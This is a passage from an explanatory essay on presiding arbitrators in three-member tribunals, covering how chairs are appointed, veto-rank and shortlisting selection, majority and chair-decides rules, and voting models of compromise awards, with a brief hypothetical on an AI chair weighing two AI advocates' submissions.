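# The presiding arbitrator between two party-appointed arbitrators, and whether the role produces compromise awards

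## Three-member tribunals and the meanings of compromise

Arbitration is a private alternative to court in which two parties submit a legal dispute to one or more people they choose and agree in advance to accept the outcome. Most often, they agree to this through a clause in a contract signed before the dispute arises, as Drahozal (2008) explains in *Busting Arbitration Myths*. An arbitrator issues a binding decision, called an award, unlike a mediator, who helps the two sides reach their own settlement and cannot impose one. National courts enforce foreign awards under the New York Convention, a treaty with more than 165 member states according to WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property, which runs its own arbitration centre. Courts can set an award aside only on narrow grounds.

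A tribunal usually has one member or three. Three is the default in the model statute that UNCITRAL (2006), the United Nations commission on international trade law, offers to national legislatures. Each party appoints one arbitrator, and these two party-appointed arbitrators appoint the third. The third, called the presiding arbitrator or chair, leads the tribunal and has the vote that usually decides the matter when the other two disagree.

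Kleros and Tata arbitrated a dispute over two non-disclosure agreements before a tribunal of this kind, and the case later came before the Singapore International Commercial Court (2026). Kleros, the claimant, started the arbitration in November 2020 and nominated Stuart Isaacs. Tata, the respondent, nominated A K Ganguli, and Lawrence Boo presided. The arbitration had two phases, the first on liability (whether Tata had broken the agreements) and the second on causation and quantum (whether a breach had caused any loss, and how much money would compensate for it).

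In most modern systems, a party-appointed arbitrator must be as impartial as the chair and owes no allegiance to the party that appointed them. The UK Supreme Court confirmed this rule for English law in *Halliburton v Chubb* (2020), but accepted that some parties, perhaps many, expect sympathy from the person they appoint. It quoted Martin Hunter, a professor who also acted as counsel, who wanted an appointee with "the maximum predisposition towards my client, but with the minimum appearance of bias". The court added that the chair bears a particularly heavy responsibility where parties think this way.

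The chair has long been suspected of favouring compromise, because someone who sits between two colleagues, each leaning towards one side, may find it easiest to give each of them something. Lawyers call this "splitting the baby". The international lawyer W. Michael Reisman wrote in 1992 that compromise is "almost forced upon a chairman" in that position. *Challenging the “Splitting the Baby” Myth in International Arbitration* (Weber, Pascuzzo S. and colleagues, 2014) quotes him but argues that the practice is mostly a myth.

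"Splitting the baby" is a poor name for a compromise award. In 1 Kings 3, two women claim the same infant, and King Solomon orders the child divided between them with a sword. One woman begs him to let her rival have the child alive, while the other accepts the division. Solomon then gives the child to the woman who begged, which in an arbitrator's terms is an all-or-nothing award on the merits. As Drahozal points out, Solomon only threatened to split the baby, to find out who the mother was.

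### What the parties asked the tribunal to do

A compromise is acceptable if the parties want one. They can settle at any time, and they can authorise the arbitrators to decide by general fairness instead of law, which lawyers call deciding *ex aequo et bono* or as *amiable compositeur*. Under article 28 of the UNCITRAL model law, the arbitrators have that power only if the parties expressly grant it. Otherwise they must decide on the merits, meaning what the facts and the applicable law require. A compromise award is one that arbitrators move towards the middle of the parties' positions for reasons other than the merits or the parties' wishes.

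Some arbitrators may put fairness ahead of the law without permission. George (2015), in *The Hidden Amiable Compositeur*, discusses a survey in which a quarter of experienced American arbitrators felt free, at least some of the time, to follow their own sense of fairness even against the applicable law. She warns against reading too much into this result, since most respondents seemed to work mainly on domestic cases. She also thinks that many arbitrators who do this sincerely believe they are doing right, and that some parties expect it of them.

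A party who suspects that the tribunal cut the claim in half to avoid conflict can usually do little about it. An arbitral tribunal's findings of fact are not open to appeal, and often its findings of law are not either, as the UK Supreme Court noted when comparing arbitrators with judges.

### One award of 5 million, four explanations

People use "splitting the baby" for at least four things: a figure at the midpoint, a trade between arbitrators, an agreement on wording or reasons, and a partial award on the merits. One invented case can illustrate all four. A hotel owner hires a builder to renovate a hotel, is unhappy with the work, and claims 10 million in arbitration. The builder says it owes nothing. The tribunal awards 5 million.

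Two simple measures describe where that award falls. The claim ratio is the amount awarded divided by the amount claimed, here 5/10, or 0.5. The position in the gap takes account of the respondent's figure as well:

(award − respondent's figure) / (claimant's figure − respondent's figure) = (5 − 0) / (10 − 0) = 0.5

The two measures agree here because the builder's figure is zero. If the builder had admitted owing 2 million, the claim ratio would still be 0.5, but the position in the gap would be 3/8, or 0.375, and the midpoint would be 6 million.

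The crudest form of compromise is to award the midpoint between the parties' figures. The arbitrators might agree that the builder broke the contract but be unable to follow the accountants' rival valuations, and so settle on 5 million because it is halfway, when working through the evidence would have led them to a loss of 8 million. This is the caricature of arbitration, and George accepts that there is little or no evidence for it as a general habit. She does describe milder versions, such as a tribunal that takes a shortcut on damages when the valuation rules are hard.

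In a trade, the arbitrators may understand the case well. Suppose the owner's appointee thinks the builder is liable for the full 10 million, and the builder's appointee thinks there was no breach. The builder's appointee offers to sign a finding of breach if the damages are reduced to 5 million, and the chair, who wants a unanimous award, agrees. The owner wins on liability but gets only half the damages, although none of the arbitrators believes 5 million is the right amount. Weber and colleagues regard this bargaining, which gives each party the comfort of a partial victory, as the real vice. They also cite another lawyer's suspicion that legal costs, which tribunals tend to settle at the end and with wide discretion, sometimes become part of the bargain.

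Compromise on wording or reasons is much less objectionable, because it can leave the sum unchanged. Suppose the chair and the owner's appointee each conclude separately that the builder owes 5 million, one because of a warranty in the contract and the other because of a letter in which the builder admitted the defects. They have to sign a single text, so they discuss it, and one persuades the other that the warranty is the better ground. They also remove a harsh sentence about the builder's honesty, which makes the third arbitrator willing to sign. The builder still owes 5 million. Weber and colleagues treat this as an ordinary part of deliberation, as does Pierre Tercier, a Swiss professor who has chaired more than 100 international arbitrations. In a talk covered in Wolters Kluwer's *What Really Matters When an Arbitration Award is Made*, he denied that tribunals average their members'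 opinions but allowed for some compromise at the drafting stage, though he was describing his own profession from a chair's point of view.

Persuasion and trading can be hard to tell apart. If one arbitrator honestly values the loss at 4 million and another at 6 million, and they end up at 5, an outsider could describe it either way. The difference is whether each came to think 5 million was right or merely stopped objecting. Derains, a former secretary general of the International Chamber of Commerce's arbitration court, draws the same line in *The Arbitrator's Deliberation*, writing that "the deliberation is not a negotiation". He thinks arbitrators should try to convince a dissenting colleague and, if they fail, let the majority prevail without haggling for a unanimous award.

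The last type, a partial award on the merits, is not a compromise. The owner claims 10 million, made up of 5 million for repairs and 5 million for lost bookings. The tribunal allows the repairs because the invoices prove them, and rejects the lost bookings because the contract excludes liability for them. Even a bitterly divided tribunal can reach this result honestly. Derains observes that when both party-appointed arbitrators are partisan, which he thinks rare, the majority changes from claim to claim. Here the chair would vote with the owner's appointee on repairs and with the builder's appointee on bookings, and the outcome would look like a swap to anyone who saw only the total.

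A tribunal may just as properly reach 5 million by other routes, for example by finding that both sides share the blame. But an award at one extreme can be as much of an error as an award in the middle. Arbitration Forums' *Attention Arbitrators*, a notice to people who decide car-accident claims, responds to members who felt that too many decisions put all of the fault on one driver, which is the opposite of the usual complaint. Claimants in these cases often ask for 100 per cent and respondents admit nothing, and the notice advises arbitrators to ignore those positions and assign fault as the evidence warrants.

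Or the evidence of loss may be incomplete. Weber and colleagues quote the arbitrator Mark Kantor, who expects a tribunal in that case to award what the loss was "worth at least", so the claimant is not compensated for any loss it cannot prove. Claimants also inflate their demands. If the owner's true loss was 5 million and its lawyers doubled the figure as a precaution, an award with a claim ratio of 0.5 compensates the owner in full.

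### Telling them apart

The amount awarded cannot by itself distinguish these cases, so Weber and colleagues insist on reading what the arbitrators wrote. A reader can check an award that lists the items of loss and explains why each succeeds or fails. A tribunal invites suspicion if it finds a serious breach, praises the claimant's evidence and then halves the damages in a sentence. Under the UNCITRAL Model Law, arbitrators must give reasons unless the parties have settled or agreed that none are needed.

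An award's written reasons are limited evidence of whether the tribunal compromised, because the arbitrators who struck the bargain also write the reasons. A tribunal that traded liability for a low sum could still write a respectable paragraph on why lost bookings are too speculative. George makes the same point about arbitrators who decide by fairness, who may cite the legal rules without working out what result those rules would produce. Derains admits that a unanimous award can also hide disagreement, since a dissenter may see no use in telling the parties. Only the deliberations would show whether the tribunal compromised, and arbitrators are supposed to keep those confidential.

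Compromise awards can also fall far from the midpoint. George mentions consolation prizes for the loser and unexplained cuts to the winner's claim. If the builder owed the hotel owner nothing and the tribunal awarded 1 million as consolation, that compromise award's position in the gap would be 0.1. If the builder owed all 10 million and the tribunal cut it to 8 million, the position would be 0.8. The counts that show few commercial awards near the middle would not identify either award as a compromise.

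### The same question for an AI chair

If AI systems replace the people, the question needs restating. Two AI advocates, each instructed to argue for one side, receive the same case file and write partisan submissions. An AI chair reads both and produces the decision. The worry is that its answer will move towards the middle even when the evidence doesn't support a middle position.

Let *m* be the answer that the evidence supports and *a* the chair's answer, both on a scale from 0 (one advocate's figure) to 1 (the other's). The chair drifts towards compromise if the advocates' disagreement in itself pulls *a* away from *m* and towards 0.5. A chair that answers 0.7 when the evidence supports 0.9 may have drifted, but one that answers 0.5 when the evidence supports 0.5 is right.

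Ordinary mistakes can look like compromise. If the evidence supports 1.0, at one end of the range, and the chair must choose a figure between the two submissions, any error moves the answer toward the middle. A cleaner test is to change the demands while keeping the evidence fixed. Suppose the invoices in the hotel case prove a loss of 5 million, and the owner's advocate asks for 20 million instead of 10 million without adding any documents. A chair who decides on the merits still awards 5 million, while one who splits the difference between zero and the demand awards 10 million. Under the original demand, both would have awarded 5 million, so the award could not have shown which method the chair used.

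Doubt about the facts can also lead a chair to a middling award. A chair who thinks it 60 per cent likely that the builder broke the contract might award the owner 6 million of a 10 million loss, weighting the loss by the probability of breach. A common-law judge with the same doubts would award all 10 million, because the owner has shown that a breach is more likely than not. The chair has misapplied the standard of proof, and the award is too close to the middle even if the chair wasn't trying to please anyone.

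The comparison with human tribunals is imperfect. An AI advocate is openly partisan and has no vote, unlike a party-appointed arbitrator, who votes and is supposed to be impartial. An AI chair that decides alone needs no majority, so it doesn't have to trade concessions or persuade a reluctant colleague to sign. This makes it more like a sole arbitrator who has heard counsel for both sides. Derains thinks deciding alone is harder than sitting with colleagues, because nobody forces a sole arbitrator to test a first impression. He advises every arbitrator to assume in turn that each party is right, examine the case on each assumption, and only then decide. An AI chair told to "reconcile" two submissions has been given a different task, and it might reach a middle answer only because it was following that instruction.

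## How presiding arbitrators are chosen and how tribunals vote

Parties to an arbitration can agree on almost any way of choosing the chair. If they haven't, the law or rules governing their arbitration supply a default. Some defaults leave the choice to the two party-appointed arbitrators, others to the parties themselves or an outside institution. The defaults also differ on what happens when three arbitrators reach three different conclusions.

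### Who picks the chair

Article 11 of the UNCITRAL Model Law gives the two party-appointed arbitrators thirty days to agree on a chair. If they fail, either party can ask a national court, or another body designated by the country, to appoint one. After a similar deadlock in *Halliburton v Chubb*, the High Court in London appointed a chair whom Chubb had proposed and Halliburton had opposed.

The parties usually have a say even when the two arbitrators make the appointment. The International Bar Association's 2013 guidelines on party representation allow a party's lawyers to talk privately with their own appointee about who should preside. In the hotel case, the owner's lawyers might give their appointee a few names, hear which names the builder's side has offered, and ask the appointee to refuse some of them. Each side has an informal veto because both arbitrators must agree on the choice.

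In one variant of American practice, the two arbitrators who choose the chair may be openly partisan. The New York City Bar's *Arbitrator Appointment Procedures of Arbitral Institutions in Commercial Arbitrations* (2018) describes the 2013 commercial rules of the American Arbitration Association (AAA), a large administrator of domestic cases. Under those rules, party-appointed arbitrators had to be impartial unless the parties specifically agreed otherwise. If the two arbitrators did not appoint a chair by the parties' deadline, or within 14 days if the parties had set none, the AAA could appoint one.

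Under the ICSID Convention, the parties choose the presiding arbitrator by agreement. ICSID is the World Bank's centre for disputes between foreign investors and states. Under article 37, if the parties have not agreed on the number of arbitrators and how to appoint them, each party appoints one and the parties together choose a third, who is president of the tribunal. If the tribunal is still incomplete 90 days after ICSID sends notice that it has registered the case, either party can use article 38 to ask the chairman of ICSID's Administrative Council, who is the president of the World Bank, to fill the empty seats. The chairman must consult both parties as far as possible and may not appoint a national of the state in the dispute or of the investor's state.

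ICSID also has an intermediate step before anyone imposes a choice. Its secretary-general proposes possible chairs, whom the parties are free to accept or reject. Gaukrodger (2018) calls this a ballot in his OECD paper, *Appointing Authorities and the Selection of Arbitrators in Investor-State Dispute Settlement*. He considers naming the chair, when nobody else can agree on one, to be the most important job of any appointing authority. Government officials who discussed an earlier draft also stressed how much the chair's identity matters to the outcome.

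The International Chamber of Commerce (ICC), a business organisation based in Paris, has an International Court of Arbitration that appoints arbitrators and reviews draft awards but does not decide the disputes. Under article 13(6) of the ICC's *2026 Arbitration Rules*, in force since 1 June 2026, the Court appoints the president unless the parties have agreed on another procedure. It normally asks one of the ICC's national committees to propose someone, but it can ask again, ask another committee or appoint someone directly. The president may not share a nationality with any party unless the circumstances are appropriate and no party objects.

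Most ICC parties don't use that default, and usually the two party-appointed arbitrators agree on a president instead. The ICC (2026) counted 375 presidents of three-member tribunals in 2025, when the same default applied. The co-arbitrators (the other two members) nominated 208 of them (55 per cent), the Court appointed 126 (34 per cent), the parties nominated 40 (11 per cent) and another authority appointed one. Some of the Court's appointments may have followed a failed attempt to agree, so the share of parties who opted out of the default could be higher.

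Jan Paulsson, a prominent arbitrator, proposed in the American Bar Association's *International Arbitration Committee Newsletter Regarding Arbitrator Appointments* (2013) that a neutral body should appoint all three arbitrators unless the parties choose them jointly or expressly agree to appoint one each. He argues that appointments by one party, among other problems, push tribunals towards compromise. He also suggests that the parties could agree on a chair, who then selects the other two arbitrators. But in a 2012 survey by Queen Mary University of London and the law firm White & Case, cited in the newsletter, 76 per cent of respondents preferred that each party appoint one arbitrator. Support was 83 per cent among lawyers in private practice and 66 per cent among arbitrators.

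### Striking and ranking names

An institution that has to appoint a chair can involve the parties by sending them a list of candidates. The UNCITRAL Arbitration Rules, which parties can adopt in their contract and which are separate from the Model Law, use this method when the two party-appointed arbitrators cannot agree on a chair. Under articles 8 and 9, the appointing authority sends both parties the same list of at least three names. Each party has fifteen days to delete the names it objects to and rank the rest. The authority then appoints someone from the names neither party deleted, following the parties' preferences as far as it can. If no names remain, it makes its own choice. The parties can agree not to use a list, and the authority can decide that a list does not suit the case.

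Economists call a stricter version of this procedure veto-rank. The list has an odd number of names, *n*, and each side must strike (*n* − 1)/2 of them and rank the rest. The surviving candidate with the lowest combined rank is chosen, and a lottery breaks ties. At least one name always survives because the two sides together can strike at most *n* − 1 names.

Suppose an institution sends the hotel owner and the builder five names. The table gives the owner's true preferences and two possible sets of preferences for the builder.

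| Preference | Owner | Builder, if opposed | Builder, if partly agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | Adler | Evans | Brandt |
| 2nd | Brandt | Diaz | Adler |
| 3rd | Cheng | Cheng | Cheng |
| 4th | Diaz | Brandt | Diaz |
| 5th | Evans | Adler | Evans |

If the builder's preferences are the reverse of the owner's, the owner strikes Diaz and Evans, the builder strikes Adler and Brandt, and Cheng becomes chair without anyone having to count ranks. Each side gets its third choice of the five.

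Now suppose the two sides partly agree, because Diaz is slow and Evans charges too much. If both are honest, each strikes Diaz and Evans. Adler and Brandt each receive a 1 and a 2, for a total of 3, while Cheng's total is 6. A lottery decides between Adler and Brandt.

The owner can do better by being less honest. It expects the builder to strike Diaz anyway, so it can strike Brandt and Evans instead. If the builder stays honest, only Adler and Cheng survive, and Adler wins by 3 to 5. But if the builder also strikes tactically, removing Adler and Evans, only Cheng and Diaz survive. Cheng then wins by 4 to 6, although both parties preferred Adler and Brandt to Cheng.

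De Clippel, Eliaz and Knight (2014), in *On the Selection of Arbitrators*, studied this problem in theory and in the laboratory. They wanted a procedure that never selects an arbitrator when another candidate would be better for both sides (Pareto efficiency), and never gives either side someone below the middle of its own ranking. Veto-rank always meets both conditions when both sides play honestly. In the example, though, honest play is not an equilibrium, because at least one side can gain by changing its choice while the other stays honest.

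When the parties know each other's preferences and submit their choices simultaneously, no procedure, including veto-rank, can guarantee that its equilibria pass both tests for every possible pair of rankings. De Clippel and colleagues therefore looked at procedures in which one side moves first. They proved that only one selection rule passes both tests when the procedure has two steps and either party may go first. This rule can be produced by shortlisting, in which one side picks (*n* + 1)/2 names and the other chooses the arbitrator from those.

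With five names, the first side shortlists three and the other side chooses one of them. If the two sides partly agree and the owner goes first, it can offer Adler, Diaz and Evans, and the builder will choose Adler. If the builder goes first, it can secure Brandt in the same way, so the procedure needs a coin toss to be fair. If the two sides have opposed preferences, the owner's best shortlist is Adler, Brandt and Cheng. The builder then chooses Cheng, who would also be the result if both sides struck names honestly.

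#### What students did in the laboratory

The experiment involved 158 undergraduates at New York University, 70 using veto-rank and 88 using shortlisting. In each of 40 rounds, the software paired them at random, and each pair selected one of five options, worth between nothing and a dollar to each player. They played ten rounds with each of four patterns of preferences. A "failed" outcome in the table below is one that failed at least one of the two tests.

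| How the two players' preferences compared | Honest players under veto-rank | Failed outcomes, veto-rank | Failed outcomes, shortlisting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completely opposed | 50% | 27% | 18% |
| Top two reversed, the rest identical | 43% | 9% | 3% |
| First and third choices swapped, the rest identical | 31% | 12% | 11% |
| A more mixed pattern | 26% | 21% | 10% |

Most players were not honest. They changed their strikes according to the other player's preferences, which suggests strategy more than confusion. Shortlisting did better in every preference pattern, although the difference was negligible when each player's first choice was the other's third.

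Shortlisting raised the two players' combined earnings by only 2 to 3 per cent in the three patterns where the total payoff could vary. When preferences were completely opposed, experience removed shortlisting's advantage over veto-rank. Among players who faced that pattern at the end of their session, 11 per cent of outcomes failed under veto-rank and 13 per cent under shortlisting. Practice did not help veto-rank in the other patterns.

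Shortlisting did worse than expected in the third pattern because some players punished greed. Both players had the same second choice, an obvious compromise. The first player could leave it out and shortlist a personal favourite with two options that both players disliked. Some second players responded by choosing one of the disliked options, giving up money to deny the first player a win. De Clippel and colleagues saw much less of this when the first player had no compromise to offer, and they conclude that players were reacting to an unfair intention. Many first players seem to have expected this reaction, since 42 per cent included the compromise in their shortlist. Business parties with lawyers and large sums at stake may be less inclined to spite each other.

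Real parties seem to play strategically too, though the evidence is weaker. De Clippel and colleagues examined cases from 1985 to 1996 at the New Jersey Public Employment Relations Commission, which used veto-rank to choose arbitrators for disputes between public employers and unions. They found 249 instances in which an employer saw the same two arbitrators on two different lists and neither had been chosen in the meantime. In about a third, the employer reversed its ranking of the two. An employer that ranked honestly would not do that if its opinion of an arbitrator changed only through direct experience. But an employer might also hear about an arbitrator from others, or want different expertise for a different dispute, so some reversals may not have been tactical.

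### Whether vetoes favour moderates

The Cheng example suggests how mutual vetoes could put moderates in the chair. Suppose Adler's record is the most favourable to owners, Evans's is the most favourable to builders, and the parties care only about which side a candidate's record favours. Each side then strikes the candidates who lean towards the other, and the middle candidate remains. The laboratory results support this once players have had practice. When preferences were completely opposed, only the middle option could pass both tests, and players who faced such preferences late in the session reached that option 89 per cent of the time under veto-rank.

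Parties choosing a real arbitrator also care about things like fees, expertise and delay. In the New Jersey cases, employers and unions often struck the same names and ranked the others similarly. Two sides with completely opposed preferences, playing in equilibrium, would never strike the same name. An earlier study of the same agency by the economists Bloom and Cavanagh also found partial overlap, although employers ranked economists higher than unions did. The parties there probably struck some candidates for leaning too far one way and others for being slow, expensive or unsuitable. Strikes of the second kind are not evidence of whether the process selects moderates.

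Even where vetoes favour moderates, an arbitrator can have a moderate reputation without habitually splitting awards. Suppose two candidates, Marsh and Novak, have each decided ten building disputes. In five of each set, the evidence entitled the owner to its full claim, and in the other five it entitled the owner to nothing. Marsh decided every case on the merits, awarding the full claim in the first five and nothing in the rest, while Novak awarded half the claim in all ten regardless of the merits. Both have an average claim ratio of 0.5 and neither appears to favour owners or builders, so both could survive a round of strikes.

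If the parties could read all twenty awards, an owner with a strong case should want Marsh, and a builder who expects to lose should want Novak. Two nervous parties with an evenly balanced case might both choose Novak, because splitting the claim is less risky than an even chance of winning or losing all of it. Mutual vetoes would then favour an arbitrator who splits awards. But if one side is confident, it can strike Novak, and the parties may end up with a chair they both know very little about.

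Commercial parties seldom have that much information. ICC arbitrators must generally keep their cases confidential, so a party judging a possible chair relies heavily on reputation and word of mouth. Outsiders know even less, because the institutions Gaukrodger examined did not disclose the lists of candidates they prepared. To find out whether vetoes select people who split awards, a researcher would need the full list of candidates, both sides' strikes and the candidates' later awards. De Clippel and colleagues had the lists and strikes for New Jersey, but they studied how the parties chose arbitrators and did not examine the chosen arbitrators' later decisions.

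### When three arbitrators disagree

Suppose the arbitrators in the hotel case all agree that the builder broke the contract, but disagree about the size of the loss. The owner's appointee puts it at 10 million, the chair at 6 million and the builder's appointee at 2 million, so no figure has two votes.

Under some rules, the tribunal cannot issue an award until two members support the same result. Article 48 of the ICSID Convention requires a majority of the votes of all members. Article 33 of the UNCITRAL Arbitration Rules also requires a majority for an award, as does article 29 of the Model Law unless the parties have agreed otherwise. If there is no majority, the UNCITRAL rules allow the chair to decide procedural questions alone, subject to any revision by the full tribunal, but not the award. Under a majority requirement, at least one arbitrator in the hotel case would have to change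 position, and arbitrators have sometimes concurred in a result they disliked to form a majority.

Other rules let the chair break the deadlock. Under article 35(1) of the ICC rules (article 32(1) in the 2021 version), the tribunal decides by majority, and if there is no majority, the president makes the award alone. Section 20 of the English Arbitration Act 1996 also lets the chair's view prevail when there is no majority, unless the parties have agreed otherwise. Under either text, the chair in the hotel case could award 6 million without persuading either co-arbitrator, and so has less need to bargain for a vote.

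This power does not let the chair overrule the other two arbitrators when they agree. If the owner's appointee came down to 5 million and the builder's appointee came up to the same figure, they would form a majority, and the chair could only dissent. The chair can therefore be outvoted only if the two arbitrators who started furthest apart agree.

Such an agreement seems to be rare. Of the 322 partial and final awards that three-member ICC tribunals made in 2025, 45 (14 per cent) were majority decisions. A party-nominated arbitrator dissented in 34 of those, and the ICC could not identify the dissenter in the other 11, so no president is known to have dissented. The ICC does not report separately how many presidents decided alone. Its figures also cannot show how often a president altered a proposed award to win over a colleague, since such a bargain can lead to a unanimous award.

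### Chairs and umpires

A chair sits and votes with the other two arbitrators throughout the case, and often does more of the work. The New York City Bar describes an AAA option for disputes over $1 million in which the chair handles the early stages alone, including procedure and the exchange of documents, and the other two join for the evidentiary hearing.

Under section 21 of the English Arbitration Act, unless the parties agree otherwise, an umpire attends the proceedings and receives the same documents as the other two arbitrators but, unlike a presiding arbitrator, has no vote while they can agree. If they cannot agree on a matter, they must notify the parties and the umpire in writing. The umpire then replaces them and decides as a sole arbitrator would.

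In the hotel case, the two party-appointed arbitrators could outvote a chair under the English statute by agreeing on 5 million. They could not outvote an umpire who had taken over from them, because they would no longer be members of the tribunal. The umpire would also have no reason to offer either of them a concession in return for a vote. In American reinsurance disputes, however, lawyers commonly use "umpire" for a third arbitrator who sits and votes with the other two, which is a chair in the English sense.

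## Theories of why a chair would or would not split the difference

One common reason for expecting compromise awards is that a chair, unlike an umpire who has taken over a case, usually needs a colleague's vote and may have to make concessions to get it. Other reasons are that arbitrators want both sides to hire them again, and that a middle figure can be the honest answer when the evidence is unclear.

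### The need for a second vote

Reisman (1989), in *The Breakdown of the Control Mechanism in ICSID Arbitration*, wrote that sitting with two party-appointed colleagues almost forces a "dynamic of compromise" on the chair. He made the point briefly, in an article on how ICSID committees should review awards. Spelled out, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Several codes of ethics let party-appointed arbitrators argue for the side that appointed them.
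2. They may not communicate with that side, so the arbitrators have to strike any deal among themselves.
3. An award needs two votes. Reisman leaves this step unstated, but Weber and colleagues supply it when they explain his claim: arbitrators who need a majority must keep deliberating until they have one.
4. The chair therefore has to give a colleague something in return for a signature.

Reisman thought compromise was an unspoken function of many tribunals and did not condemn it, though he accepted that arbitrators who ignore the applicable law without the parties' permission exceed their powers. He wanted review committees to ask whether a suspected compromise was fair and workable, and to be lenient about its legal reasoning, which he expected to be loose because the arbitrators would have to justify a bargain in legal terms. He also called a unanimous award one of the most dramatic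 signs of a compromise.

Reisman's example was Amco v Indonesia, an ICSID case in which a unanimous tribunal awarded about $3 million on a claim of $12 million plus interest. He believed the tribunal thought it was making an adequate compromise. But about a quarter of the claim is well below the middle, and the total alone doesn't show whether the tribunal compromised or found only part of the claim justified on the merits. If it was a compromise, it didn't placate Indonesia, which asked a committee to annul the award.

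The premise that party-appointed arbitrators are partisan fits some tribunals much better than others. Mosk (1988), in *The Role of Party-Appointed Arbitrators in International Arbitration*, describes a 1977 American code of ethics for commercial cases that treated these arbitrators as non-neutral unless the parties, the rules or the law provided otherwise. The code allowed them to be "predisposed" towards the side that appointed them but still required them to act fairly and in good faith. European practice expected all three arbitrators to be independent, and Mosk, who had been a judge on the Iran-United States Claims Tribunal, saw international arbitration moving the same way. Most systems now require impartiality, so Reisman's premise is weaker than it was in 1989, although some parties still look for a sympathetic appointee.

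#### A small voting model

Even if both colleagues are partisan, the chair may not have to move to the middle. A small model with hypothetical figures shows why.

In the hotel case, suppose the owner's appointee wants to award 10 million, the builder's appointee wants to award nothing, and the chair thinks 8 million is right. Each prefers an award closer to their own figure and knows what the others want, and any two of them can issue the award.

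If the owner's appointee holds out for 9, the chair can turn to the builder's appointee, who would rather sign for 8 than see the owner get 9. If the builder's appointee holds out for 7, the chair can get the owner's appointee to sign for 8 instead. The chair and one colleague will prefer 8 to any other figure.

This is an example of the median voter theorem. When the options lie along a single line and each member prefers options closer to their own favourite, the middle member's favourite beats every alternative in a majority vote. Here the chair is in the middle and favours 8, not 5. Reisman thought that sitting between two opponents pushed the chair to compromise, but in this example that position lets the chair avoid compromising.

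The model may also explain why the two party-appointed arbitrators rarely combine against the chair. Any figure that one of them prefers to 8 is less attractive to the other.

The chair loses this advantage if one colleague will never sign. Suppose the builder's appointee rejects any award above zero. The chair then needs the owner's appointee to sign, and that appointee can demand more than 8 million. If they meet halfway between their figures, the award is 9 million. This is further from the midpoint than the chair's own figure, and the builder owes another million because its appointee refused to sign. Weber and colleagues similarly expect openly partisan arbitrators to lose standing with the rest of the tribunal.

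If the owner's appointee won't sign, the chair has to deal with the builder's appointee, and meeting halfway gives 4 million. This looks like splitting the difference only because of the figures in this example. A chair who valued the loss at 3 million and made the same kind of deal would award 1.5 million. A patient chair can also avoid a deal by holding at 8 million and waiting, if the builder's appointee would rather sign for 8 million than have no award.

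The midpoint becomes likely when the chair wants all three signatures. Each colleague then has a veto, so the chair can't win concessions from one by threatening to side with the other. If the two are equally stubborn and the chair cares more about unanimity than about the amount, 5 million is a natural compromise. A chair who gives some weight to their own view would end up higher, for instance at 6 million, the average of the three figures.

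| What the arbitrators will do | Award in the illustration |
|---|---|
| Both colleagues are willing to sign if the alternative is worse for their side | About 8 million |
| Only the owner's appointee will ever sign | Between 8 and 10 million |
| Only the builder's appointee will ever sign | Between 0 and 8 million |
| The chair insists on unanimity | Possibly 5 million, or somewhat more if the chair's view counts |
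| The chair already favours the midpoint | 5 million |
| The chair may decide alone if there is no majority | 8 million |

A majority requirement alone does not explain awards at the midpoint. The chair must also want something else, such as unanimity. *Arbitrator Integrity* (Park, 2009) notes that a unanimous award more easily withstands a challenge, so a chair can have a respectable reason to want one. But unanimity is poor evidence of compromise. Majority decisions are uncommon in ICC cases, and arbitrators may agree simply because the case is clear.

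#### When the chair needs no vote

Under rules that let the chair decide alone when there is no majority, the chair in the model can award 8 million. This power matters most when one party-appointed arbitrator refuses to sign any award, because the other can no longer demand concessions in return for signing. A chair who wants a unanimous award may still bargain.

Removing the chair could make compromise more likely. In an imaginary debate discussed on the Kluwer Arbitration Blog, the Swiss arbitration lawyer Elliott Geisinger proposed tribunals of two party-appointed arbitrators. They would share the fees equally if they agreed. If they didn't, an umpire would join and take half, leaving them a quarter each.

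In the hotel case, if both arbitrators expect the umpire to award 8 million, they should settle near that amount. But if they have no idea what the umpire would do, 5 million may seem as good a guess as any, and agreeing on it protects their fees. A known chair with a firm opinion gives them less reason to split the difference.

#### Chairs who refuse to bargain

A chair can also keep colleagues out of the decision. Davey (1968), in *The Uses and Misuses of Tripartite Boards in Grievance Arbitration*, looked at American boards in which a union member, a company member and a neutral chair heard workers' complaints under union contracts. Davey, an economist and arbitrator who openly preferred to decide alone, thought the chair should draw on the other two for technical knowledge but not share the decision with them. He quoted Sylvester Garrett, who had long experience of such boards in the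 steel industry, on the chair's duty "to decide, not to haggle and placate".

Davey followed this advice when he chaired boards in one-off cases. He listened to his colleagues in private session but kept his proposed decision to himself. The one time he disclosed it, when he planned to reinstate a dismissed worker without back pay, the news spread through the plant before he issued the written decision. His main concern was judicial propriety, but silence also makes bargaining harder, because colleagues who don't know the chair's position can't tell how far they need to move it.

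Many grievances also leave little to bargain over. If the only question is whether to uphold a complaint, the union member votes yes, the company member votes no, and the chair's vote settles it. Liability in the hotel case works the same way. Damages are different because each of the three arbitrators can favor a different amount.

Some employers and unions wanted their board to mediate as well as judge. Davey reports that defenders of these boards valued the private session as a good place to mediate, especially where the contract was vague or silent. If both sides set up a board for that purpose, they asked for a negotiated outcome. A commercial party that asked for a decision according to law has stronger grounds to object to such an outcome.

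### Trading one issue for another

The voting model assumes that the arbitrators disagree only about a sum of money. If they disagree about several issues, the chair's position may no longer win a vote against every alternative.

Suppose the chair wants to award the owner 8 million and also to find that the builder lied about its materials. The owner's appointee cares only about the money. The builder's appointee fears the finding would ruin the builder's reputation, and would accept an award up to 3 million higher to avoid it. The two appointees can agree on 9 million with no finding of dishonesty. Both prefer that to the chair's proposal, so they can outvote the chair or threaten to do so to obtain concessions. The 9 million award would be further from the midpoint than the chair's, even though it results from a trade.

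In a milder example from Park, one arbitrator in a construction case sees defects in some turbine blades and another doesn't. The first agrees to think again about the blades and asks the others to reconsider the quality of the cement. Park regards this as a legitimate attempt to reach consensus on points where reasonable arbitrators can differ. That is right if they actually reconsider rather than swap votes.

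The parties may prepare for such bargaining in advance. *Arbitration Forums Revisited*, a paper from the National Academy of Arbitrators, a body of North American labour arbitrators, describes a system of conventional arbitration in which parties often took unreasonable positions. They seemed to believe this would help when the panel looked for a middle ground, and they wanted to give their appointees room to bargain. Few cases settled at the hearing, and any compromise took place among the arbitrators.

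Extreme demands help a party only if the tribunal responds to them. If the owner's appointee in the voting model wants 20 million instead of 10, the chair can still get a majority for 8 million. But if the chair insists on unanimity, the midpoint rises from 5 to 10 million. The parties' behaviour in the labour cases therefore suggests that they expected compromise, but it does not prove that the panels compromised.

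### The hope of another appointment

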